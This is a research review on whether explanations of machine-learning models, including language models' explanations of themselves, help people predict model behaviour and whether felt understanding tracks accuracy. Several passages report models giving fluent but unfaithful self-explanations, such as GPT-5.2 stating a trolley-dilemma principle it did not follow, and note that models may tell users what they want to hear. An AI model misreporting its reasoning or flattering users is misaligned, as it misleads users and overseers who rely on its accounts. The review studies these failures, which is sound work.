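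Colin and colleagues showed one group maps of what naturally catches the eye in a picture, regardless of what the model was doing. Those maps gave people little or no help with any set, so having something colourful to look at can't explain the gains. The difficulty of telling what in the highlighted area had affected the model seemed to predict failures better than standard measures of faithfulness did. If a map highlights a dog's head, the model could be responding to the ears, the fur or the shape of the muzzle, and each would lead to a different prediction about the next dog.

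Feature attributions therefore sometimes help people predict a model's output. But a person who has just learned to look for snow and a person looking at a highlighted dog's head could both feel that the map makes sense. Prediction scores alone can't show whether the two would rate their maps differently.

### Confidence about what an explanation leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, suggest one way that people can be right to feel they understand an explanation but wrong to feel they understand the model. They asked 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, to read explanations of models that estimated the risk of a disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one statement was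 true, but not the other.

A bar chart of feature importance shows how much a model relies on glucose, body mass index and other measurements, so a reader can tell whether glucose is the most important. But the chart doesn't show whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk, so a reader who concludes that it raises the risk is making an assumption.

People often failed to notice when an explanation lacked the information needed to judge a statement. When the information was there, they judged the statement correctly 68% of the time with the bar chart and 85% of the time with a picture of how the prediction changes with two measurements. They also found these two explanations easier to understand than the others. But they were better at recognizing missing information with counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would alter the prediction. Even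 then, only 39% correctly answered that the statement was impossible to infer.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On statements that the explanation could settle, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, for all four kinds of explanation. On the other statements, people who wrongly thought they could answer were more confident than people who saw that they couldn't. This second difference was statistically clear for the bar chart and for a display of the whole model, but not for the other two kinds.

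This could explain why ratings are such a poor guide to how well people do in simulation tests, where they face cases that the explanation doesn't directly cover. If people fill the gaps without noticing, the explanations that feel clearest could lead to the worst predictions.

However, Xuan and colleagues tested what people thought they could infer, not whether they could predict the model. A participant may have known that a high body mass index is associated with diabetes and guessed, perhaps correctly, that the model reflected this. Her answer would count as wrong because the chart didn't support it, but she might have predicted the model quite well. If the model had learned something unexpected, relying on what she already knew would have made her predictions worse.

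### Evidence of some agreement

Explanations sometimes raise both felt and tested understanding. Rong and colleagues list a study by Wang and Yin as an example, though they also cite it as a case where the two measures disagreed. Both descriptions can be true, since an explanation can raise a group's average on each measure without the same people improving on both.

Users can also underrate how well they understand an algorithm. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, which is also in the survey, showing people how a university admissions algorithm worked inside improved their test results but did not clearly raise their felt understanding, possibly because they were given too much information. Low ratings, like high ones, should therefore be treated with caution.

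The clearest recent sign of agreement between ratings and predictive accuracy comes from an experiment by Baer and colleagues, in which people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. Participants first practised on 20 curves with feedback, and they could not rely on common sense because the curves had no everyday meaning. When the explanations were fully correct, ratings correlated with accuracy at .28 to .43.

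These correlations are modest. If ratings and accuracy both followed bell curves, then of two participants picked at random, the one who gave the higher rating would be the better predictor about 59% of the time at the lower correlation and 64% at the higher one. Only 51 people saw the fully correct explanations, so the true value of the .43 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .6. Baer and colleagues also treated this analysis as exploratory, meaning they hadn't committed in advance to testing for a link.

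The correlations were mostly close to zero when the explanations were less accurate, but this is only limited evidence that ratings are informative only if explanations are faithful. With groups of about 50, chance could easily produce a correlation of .28 in one group and zero in the other, although a difference between .43 and zero would be harder to attribute to chance. If the pattern is real, users outside such an experiment usually can't tell whether their own feeling of understanding is informative, because they rarely know how faithful an explanation is.

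Other recent studies collect both measures in ways that make them hard to compare. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a model's output, reported their confidence and rated how understandable, plausible and helpful its explanation was. But they saw the explanation for each text while making their prediction, and the explanation may have revealed the answer. The researchers also chose texts so that the models were right 80% to 90% of the time, so a participant who could classify the texts herself would score about that well by assuming that the model agreed with her. If she also felt confident and liked the explanation, her ratings would match her score even if she had learned nothing about the model.

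*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested people's understanding of systems that recommend one option to a group whose members have different tastes. Participants rated two statements, one of which was "I can predict how the model will behave," a wording unusually close to predictive success. They rated the statements before and after answering six test questions, but the analysis uses only the later ratings. By then, participants knew how hard the questions were, so their ratings might match their actual understanding better than the ratings of ordinary users, who never take a test.

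Most of the evidence concerns explanation methods and models from around 2020. Hase and Bansal's text model classified single sentences, and Chromik and colleagues' random forest used seven facts about each applicant. The results are a good reason not to choose between methods like LIME and SHAP by asking users which they prefer. They are weaker evidence about explanations that work differently, such as those a language model writes in plain sentences and can expand on request.

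### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would measure felt understanding and predictive success in the same units. Before the test, each participant would say how many of the next 64 outputs they expected to predict correctly, then give a percentage confidence with each prediction. Nobody would see any results until the end. The number 64 is arbitrary, but the test should be long enough to limit the effect of luck. If someone's true accuracy is 60%, luck typically shifts their score by about 17 percentage points on eight questions, compared with about 6 points on 64.

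The explanations would have to include some that help, like the maps that highlighted snow, and some that don't. Otherwise there would be no differences in success for the ratings to track. One group would see no explanations and another would see placebo maps. A third group would give every rating without taking the test, which would show how much ratings drift from repetition alone.

Participants would not see explanations of the test items, and the model would be right on half of those items. Some items would follow directly from what the explanations had covered, others would go beyond it, and the two kinds would be scored separately. If the pattern Xuan and colleagues found carries over to predictions, participants' confidence should track their success on the first kind but not on the second.

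To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .2 between people's ratings and their scores, an experiment needs about 190 people for each explanation method. Detecting a correlation of .5 between the methods' average ratings and their average gains takes about 30 methods. An experiment large enough to detect both would need around 5,700 people.

The answer could differ between individual predictions and explanations. Users might know which of their own predictions are likely to be wrong, even if the explanations they rate highest help them no more than the rest. A user could then rely on her confidence to judge each prediction, but a developer still shouldn't choose an explanation by its ratings. If ratings didn't track success at either level, even though success varied widely and the intervals were narrow enough to exclude a useful link, people who distrust the feeling of understanding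 would be right about the users in the experiment. Testing whether they are also right about researchers would require repeating the experiment with researchers.

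## Do language models' explanations of themselves help people predict them?

A language model can explain its own answers in sentences that almost anybody can follow. These self-explanations are a hard case because the system that gave the answer also writes the explanation. Chen and colleagues, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that language models learn to imitate people explaining human decisions. A model can therefore write a good, readable account of how a person might have reached the answer, even if the model reached it another way.

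*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. A model may also give a coherent but misleading reason because it is biased, invents facts or tells users what they want to hear. Self-explanations are also hard to test, because the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers worse.

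A self-explanation could still help people predict the model even if it leaves out nearly everything the network computed, because it might state a rule that the model follows.

### Checking an explanation against related questions

Chen and colleagues tested whether models follow the rules they state. One of their examples shows the procedure:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and explains its answer. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca, it said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork.
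2. A language model writes related questions, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
3. Readers decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies. Here it implies "yes". The researchers drop questions for which it implies nothing.
4. GPT-4 answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the implied ones. It said that pork belly was not hard to find.

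Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of the remaining questions that get the implied answer. They also measured generality, which is how varied those questions are, calculated as one minus the average similarity between pairs of them.

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. Readers infer that it will say "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?", and "no" to "Would a robin need a bridge to cross a river?" The model says "no" to all three. All three answers are true, but the explanation's precision is only 1/3, because precision measures how often the model's answers match what readers inferred from the explanation.

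One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words across them, ignoring common words like "can". The penguin and ostrich questions share one word out of three, and the robin question shares none with either. The average similarity is (1/3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/9, so generality is 1 − 1/9 = 8/9. Without the robin question, generality would be 2/3.

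On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning step by step before answering (chain of thought) made no clear difference compared with answering first and justifying the answer afterwards. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. But nobody tried to predict the answers without the explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

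Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent it was. Two models each produced explanations in two ways for the same task, and across these explanations, plausibility and precision had a correlation of only about 0.01 to 0.02. Two people's plausibility ratings correlated at nearly 0.4, so the researchers concluded that noise in the ratings could not explain the near-zero correlation with precision.

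That rules out noise in the plausibility ratings better than noise in the precision scores. Only about 59% of the related questions had an implied answer, so about six out of ten would count towards an explanation's precision score. With six questions, an explanation whose true precision is 80% would score 100% about a quarter of the time and 67% or less about a third of the time. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The result is still a good reason not to substitute plausibility ratings for a prediction test, but it doesn't show that plausibility and precision are unrelated.

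The same test is harder to run on longer outputs because a reader can't infer a model's exact summary of a document from an explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) lets readers infer a range of possible outputs instead, and counts the explanation as precise if the actual output is in that range.

### What happened when people made the predictions

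*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing comparison. The 28 volunteers were students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Most used language models regularly, but only two reported in-depth knowledge of explainable AI.

In the first phase, volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's yes-or-no answer and a follow-up question. They rated how confident they were that they could work out GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, then guessed it. In the second phase, they did the same but could also see GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The researchers changed the original questions in seven ways and tested 100 predictions for each.

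| Type of follow-up question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| A premise changed | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| A word like "all" or "some" replaced | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately confident" and 4 meant "confident", but they were still wrong more than a third of the time.

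The two-point gain in accuracy is roughly 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way, so the explanations may have helped more or not at all. Hong and Roth describe the gains as modest and uneven, which fits the table better than their broader claim that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy.

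Confidence rose much more, but the explanations may not have caused all of the increase. As in Hase and Bansal's test, everyone worked without explanations first, so practice could have raised both confidence and accuracy. Volunteers might also have felt they should be more confident once they had an explanation. The averages can't show whether people were more confident in their right predictions than in their wrong ones.

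The questions with a changed premise show why a reader may not be able to predict a model's answer from its explanation. GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up question was whether they could if somebody modified them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4's explanation had mentioned shape and weight, which the modification would fix, but also that Oscars are awards and that the game would probably damage them. A reader can't tell which of these reasons the answer depended on.

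Volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. They did well when the explanation included a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up. In other cases, a convincing detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer reasoned that since the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

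### Language models as stand-in predictors

Human subjects are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model make the predictions. Hong and Roth tested both human volunteers and language models as predictors. With explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 points for GPT-4.1, compared with two points for the volunteers.

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, while the volunteers always had to guess. In one condition, GPT-4.1 used GPT-4's chains of thought to predict its answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written:

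| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted a prediction | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Right, out of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Right, out of those attempted | 86.0% | 88.1% |

GPT-4.1 gained mostly by guessing more often. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%, half the reported gain. The stand-ins also matched the volunteers poorly, making the same yes-or-no prediction on about 60% of the questions that both answered.

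Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as much as the readers agreed with one another. But those readers judged what an explanation implied, which is closer to a reading comprehension test, whereas Hong and Roth's volunteers had to predict what GPT-4 would say.

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations also comes from stand-ins. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgments about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the judgment for a similar patient, taken from the same real dataset and differing in at most two features. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

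normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The 18 models' explanations had normalized gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The gain depended heavily on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Its stated principle reads well, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted that it would not swerve.

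An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped more in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. This small advantage suggests that models have some access to their own reasons. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation, possibly because different models weigh factors such as a patient's age or symptoms in similar ways.

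*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later paper by Hong and Roth, found a similar pattern. Three small models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The researchers compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words, for example "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentences. The gains are in percentage points of exactly matching answers, with the range over the three models:

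| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose by a language model | 2 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1 to 1 |

The clumsy template that quoted a whole sentence worked far better than the fluent rewriting, so an explanation that reads better can be less helpful. This doesn't show that fluency itself does harm, because the rewriter had to fit the evidence into one concise sentence and may have dropped some of it.

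Chains of thought helped most, unlike in the two earlier studies. However, chains of thought from one model, Llama, raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24 points when it predicted Llama and by 18 points when it predicted the other models, so three-quarters of the benefit didn't depend on which model was answering. For example, one question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. A predictor can infer from this that the passage doesn't contain the answer, which helps it predict any model that reads carefully.

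### Succeeding without the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) identified a more general problem with stand-ins. They tested explanations of text classifiers, not language models' explanations of themselves, but other researchers use the same kind of stand-in for both. The stand-in was given examples of a classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's outputs on new texts.

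Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers balanced the test items so that the classifier was right on half of them. A stand-in that classified every text correctly would therefore have scored 50%. But their stand-in scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. On those datasets, it must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any examples of the classifier's behaviour. Presumably some texts lead both to make the same mistakes. Balancing therefore doesn't fully stop a stand-in from scoring well by solving the task itself.

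Adding explanations usually changed few of the predictions. For a classifier that sorted biographies into those of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method listed "dentistry" and "teeth" as signs of a dentist, while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as signs that the person was not a dentist. The stand-in scored 71.2% with either explanation. Explicitly telling it to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

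Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents the stand-in from using prior knowledge about dentists, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing which label means "dentist". Poché and colleagues designed an explanation that did only this, and it scored higher than every real method.

The explanations produced small gains with three of the four stand-ins, and the gains were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. The researchers therefore do not claim that stand-ins ignore explanations.

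If researchers report only how well a stand-in predicts with an explanation, they may learn very little about the explanation, because the stand-in may have solved the task by itself. Comparing its predictions with and without the explanation is safer, since a stand-in that doesn't need the explanation will solve the task both times. This objection therefore doesn't undermine the gains Mayne and colleagues report, and their swap of explanations between models addresses part of the remaining doubt.

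A small gain is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be useless or the stand-in may already have known what a person would have learned from it. Mayne and colleagues' gains show that self-explanations contain information that a language model can use, but a person might overlook it. Studies that use only stand-ins also can't show whether an explanation makes people feel that they understand more than they do.

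### Confidence in an answer

Other experiments measure people's confidence in a model's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, given its explanation. The questions were either trivia or mostly too specialized for people to check the answers themselves, and the models answered 50% to 63% of them correctly.

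People overestimated how often the answers were right. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the certainty of the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's confidence became better calibrated and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

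None of this measures felt understanding of the model. You can be sure that a model has named the right singer without knowing what it will say next, and someone who understands a model well may be sure that its answer is wrong. The effect of length does suggest that Hong and Roth's volunteers may have become so much more confident partly because they had a paragraph of reasoning in the second phase and none in the first, but their study can't test that explanation.

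Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, come closer to measuring predictive success because they asked people about questions the model had not yet answered. People estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments about questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to change it.

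How people generalize from what they see of a model matters because it affects what they use the model for. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that A is limited gives it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The same user, impressed by B, gives it equal numbers of questions from all three subjects, and it gets a third of them wrong. B makes more errors in use, even though it is at least as good as A in every subject, because the user gives it questions it can't answer.

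Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict how people's beliefs would change, and used it to estimate which questions people would give to different language models. When mistakes mattered a lot, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because a short interaction made people overconfident about them. This result depends on the predicted beliefs, as the researchers did not observe people using the models. People judged only whether an answer would be correct, not what it would be. They also saw no explanations, so the study shows how people can misjudge a model after seeing it do well, but not whether self-explanations make this better or worse.

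### A human study of current models

The only human predictions that test what a self-explanation adds are Hong and Roth's, and they concern GPT-4, a model from 2023. Mayne and colleagues' results give some reason to expect newer models' explanations to help people more. A decisive study would assign people at random to one of four groups, who would see a model's answer with:

- no explanation
- the model's own explanation
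- an explanation by another model that gave the same answer
- a fluent passage of the same length about the same subject that gives no reason for the answer.

Including the last two groups would make it possible to distinguish knowledge of the model from help with the task, and both from the effect of having something to read. Everyone would predict the model's answers to follow-up questions, including many where the answer changes or where the model is wrong. As in the experiment proposed for classifiers, they would report how well they think they understand the model, what score they expect, and how confident they are in each prediction. They would separately estimate the chance that the model's original answer was correct.

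The researchers would also have to ask the model each question many times and score predictions against its most common answer. Mayne and colleagues calculated that the answers of one model, Qwen3-32B, varied enough that even a predictor who always knew the most likely answer could reach a normalized gain of only 78%.

Such a study would need about 9,200 predictions in each group, or 230 people making 40 each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain from 61.4% to 63.4%. It would need more if some people predict much better than others or some questions are much easier than others. Detecting a one-point advantage of a model's own explanation over another model's would take about four times as many predictions.

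If the uninformative passage raised people's confidence as much as the model's own explanation did, but only the explanation improved their predictions, their feeling of understanding would be a response to fluent text. If the model's own explanation raised both confidence and accuracy the most, and people were most confident in the predictions they got right, the feeling would carry information about the model, even if people were overconfident throughout.

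## Do expertise, effort or feedback make the feeling more accurate?

Most people in the experiments described so far were new to the model they were judging. Even if crowd workers overrate their understanding of a loan model after four minutes, a researcher who has studied a model for a year may not. The argument that researchers also overrate their understanding therefore depends partly on how training, effort and feedback affect felt understanding.

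A remedy makes people better informed only if it improves their predictions or their ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, so lower confidence alone does not count as an improvement.

### Overrating one's own subject

In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) ran three experiments on whether expertise helps people judge how well they can explain a subject. People with more expertise were more confident that they could explain a wide range of things, but when they gave full explanations, they were surprised by the limits of their understanding.

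People with more education judged their understanding accurately when topics were merely familiar, but overrated it when topics came from their own college major. The third experiment traced this error to people not noticing how much detail they had forgotten.

The experts who showed the effect were therefore judging a subject they had once studied for a degree. A chemistry graduate may not have balanced an equation for ten years, whereas a neural network researcher may have examined her network this morning. Forgetting could still mislead the researcher when she gives a talk about a mechanism she worked out two years ago. In her current work, she is more likely to lack details she never knew, and Fisher and Keil's explanation does not cover that.

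### Data scientists and their tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people whose work is closer to the researchers' own. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in building models, then planted six such problems for 11 others to find. The model predicted whether people in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. Five of the 11 used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input feature so that users can inspect the curves. (Both models used decision trees, not neural networks.)

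In one of the planted problems, Kaur and colleagues had changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed anything odd. Another saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. Most of the successes came from two problems. Ten people doubted that a model of 1994 incomes would work today, but they had been asked about that. Eight recognized that they couldn't work out how to improve the model from 20 misclassified cases. On the other four problems, the 11 participants noticed something 11 times out of a possible 44.

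The participants still rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Average confidence fell below 5 on only one question, which asked about the 20 misclassified cases. Most participants could tell that this question had no good answer, so the lower confidence is a small sign that they could distinguish questions with good answers from those without.

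Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw scrambled displays, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. They were less confident than the other participants that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores in any of the displays meant, and about half misunderstood them completely.

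Yet people who felt they understood the displays read them better. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on four multiple-choice questions was .49, so the more confident of two randomly chosen participants would be the better reader about 66% of the time. The correlation could be lower among people using the same tool, because those with the additive model were both more accurate and more confident than those with SHAP.

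The questions also tested whether people could read a chart, for instance by asking which feature came third in importance. Someone could answer that correctly from a scrambled display and still be wrong about the model. Accuracy was no lower with the scrambled displays, so participants who rightly felt that they understood the chart could have had no good reason to feel that they understood the model.

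Experience seemed to help. People who had used machine learning for longer read the displays more accurately, trusted the explanations and the model less, and were less willing to deploy the model. The correlations with confidence were weak (−.17 and −.27), and there were exceptions. One person with four years' experience saw no red flags in scrambled displays, while another with two months' experience was worried by the spike in age.

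But every participant judged a model with planted problems, so anyone who was suspicious of all models would have looked perceptive. Researchers would have to show participants sound models as well to find out whether experienced people are more discerning or just more cautious.

### Looking for planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues included a sound model for comparison in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers for a company that sold neural networks for identifying dog breeds. They saw photographs with the network's answers and heat maps, then rated the network's readiness for sale from 1 to 5.

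Besides the working network, participants judged one trained on randomly shuffled labels, one whose last layer had been reset, and one tested on breeds that weren't in its training data. They rejected all three, mainly because the answers were wrong, and rarely cited the heat maps as a reason.

Judging those networks by their answers was sensible, since a tester who sees a beagle labelled as a pug can reject the network without a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on the answers in a task they know nothing about. For example, a radiologist's assistant who can't read an X-ray can't tell whether the network's answer is correct.

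Another fault was harder to detect from the answers. The researchers had trained a network on photographs in which each breed always appeared against the same background, such as a canyon for beagles. Participants saw it classify photographs with those same backgrounds, so its answers would have looked good even if it ignored the dogs. The average ratings were:

| Type of heat map | Sound network | Network trained on matching backgrounds |
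|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two kinds of map, people clearly preferred the sound network, and most said the faulty network's maps did not highlight what they expected. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty network slightly higher. So similar people looking for the same fault could tell the two networks apart well or not at all, depending on the kind of map. Adebayo and colleagues describe participants as unsure about the faulty network, because ratings varied widely and some people still recommended it.

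A later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), tested whether people could find a fault nobody had told them to expect. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told some participants, but not the others, that a model might rely on irrelevant signals in the images.

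Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. The first was a SmoothGrad heat map. The second, TCAV, measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with example images. The third showed the training images that most influenced the output. The table gives the median recommendation, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
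|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group firmly rejected the faulty model, and only when participants were given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal but are ineffective for finding an unknown one. TCAV is the clearest example, because it gives no score for a hospital's tag on an X-ray unless the user thinks to test for it.

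The warning lowered the TCAV group's median rating of each model by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same. People may have rejected the faulty model because they had become stricter overall. Among people with no explanation, the warning lowered the median only for the sound model. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but they show how a warning can lower confidence without helping people tell a sound model from a faulty one.

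Knowing what to look for can also cause false alarms. In tests without human participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps tended to highlight a hospital tag even when the model did not rely on it. An engineer who had learned from experience to distrust such tags could feel sure she had found a fault that wasn't there.

Neither study asked participants how well they understood the models. The participants' recommendations show whether they could use an explanation to judge a model, which is one thing a researcher's sense of understanding is supposed to help her do.

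### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

Experience helps some professionals a great deal. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out which ones. Klein had studied firefighting commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, whereas Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting mistakes in intuitive judgment. They agreed that the quality of an intuition depends on two conditions:

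- The environment is regular enough for the signs a person can see to predict what will happen.
- The person has had a good opportunity to learn those regularities.

The second condition requires feedback that is immediate and accurate, according to Larrick and Feiler in *Expertise in Decision Making*. They point out that experience can't provide accurate feedback if the task is unpredictable.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit seem to have met both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe how these nurses could detect dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but interviewers identified the signs they used, some of which were new to the medical literature. Infections produced signs that a nurse could learn to see, and a blood test soon showed whether she was right. A researcher's feeling about a network could likewise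 be informative before she can explain it.

Formal training does not replace these conditions. In a 1971 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, experienced methodologists and statisticians chose sample sizes for experiments by intuition and chose badly, although they knew the relevant rules and two of them had written statistics textbooks. A researcher who decides by intuition how many images to inspect before naming what a unit detects could make the same mistake.

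People can develop an intuition for a trained network's output only if the network has regularities they can pick up from the evidence they look at. It isn't enough that the weights stay fixed between experiments, because an encryption program is just as regular and nobody develops an intuition for its output. Arora and colleagues' participants had immediate feedback and still could hardly predict the hotel-review classifiers, though they had only 90 minutes and a researcher may have months.

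Suppose a researcher studies one model for six months. She examines hundreds of units, runs experiments and explains each result after seeing it. Because she doesn't commit to an expectation beforehand, she seldom finds out that she was wrong. She will sometimes find out anyway, such as when an edit she was counting on does nothing. But she is mostly practising explanation, and she could become very fluent and confident without getting any better at predicting the model.

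A colleague studies the same model but writes down her prediction before each experiment, for example that switching off a certain unit will make the model less likely to answer "husky". Half an hour later she knows whether she was right. If the model has learnable regularities, her predictions should improve, and she will have a record of their accuracy.

Her record supports her confidence only in similar predictions. If switching off almost any unit makes "husky" less likely, she could be right nine times out of ten without knowing what any unit does. She could also predict correctly for the wrong reason, like the woman who sorted posts by length. Some of the regularities she has learned may also no longer hold in a newly trained model.

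Kahneman and Klein also warn that subjective experience is not a reliable indicator of accuracy, so the two researchers might feel equally sure.

### Four remedies

Explaining something in writing often lowers confidence, as it did in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments and in Chromik and colleagues' moderated group, though not among their crowd workers. The evidence that writing an explanation improves discrimination is weaker, because the correlation in the Waterloo thesis may be partly an artefact. These experiments did not test whether it improved anyone's predictions. In 2009 Ylikoski knew of no studies on improving scientists' explanatory practices. He doubted that the sense of understanding would be easy to calibrate, because readers' judgments of how well they have understood a text are hard to calibrate.

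Taking a test without seeing the results did not lower ratings in either of Chromik and colleagues' groups. Zemla and Corral found that questions about mechanisms can lower ratings, but nobody has shown that the lower ratings discriminate better. Colin and colleagues suspected that a test might also improve predictions through practice, but nobody has measured this effect.

Seeing a score lowered the crowd workers' ratings by about a point. It could also improve discrimination if people who did badly lower their ratings more than people who did well, but this requires a test long enough to give a reliable score. A total score teaches people little about the model because it doesn't show which predictions were wrong. Feedback on each prediction is more informative, but participants in Popowski and colleagues' study practised with such feedback and still predicted 20 of the 25 algorithms little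 better than chance.

People can also ignore their scores. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity. A researcher might accept that most explanations of units fail and still feel certain about the one she is evaluating.

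Recording predictions in advance may not change a researcher's confidence until the results come in. It stops her from misremembering what she expected, and if she also records how sure she is, she can check her own calibration and discrimination. Suppose she reports 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. She would need about 36 predictions, or four months' work at two experiments a week, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She would need about 80 predictions to find out whether she is right more often on the half she is surer about, if the true rates for the two halves were 75% and 45%, as in the earlier example of group B.

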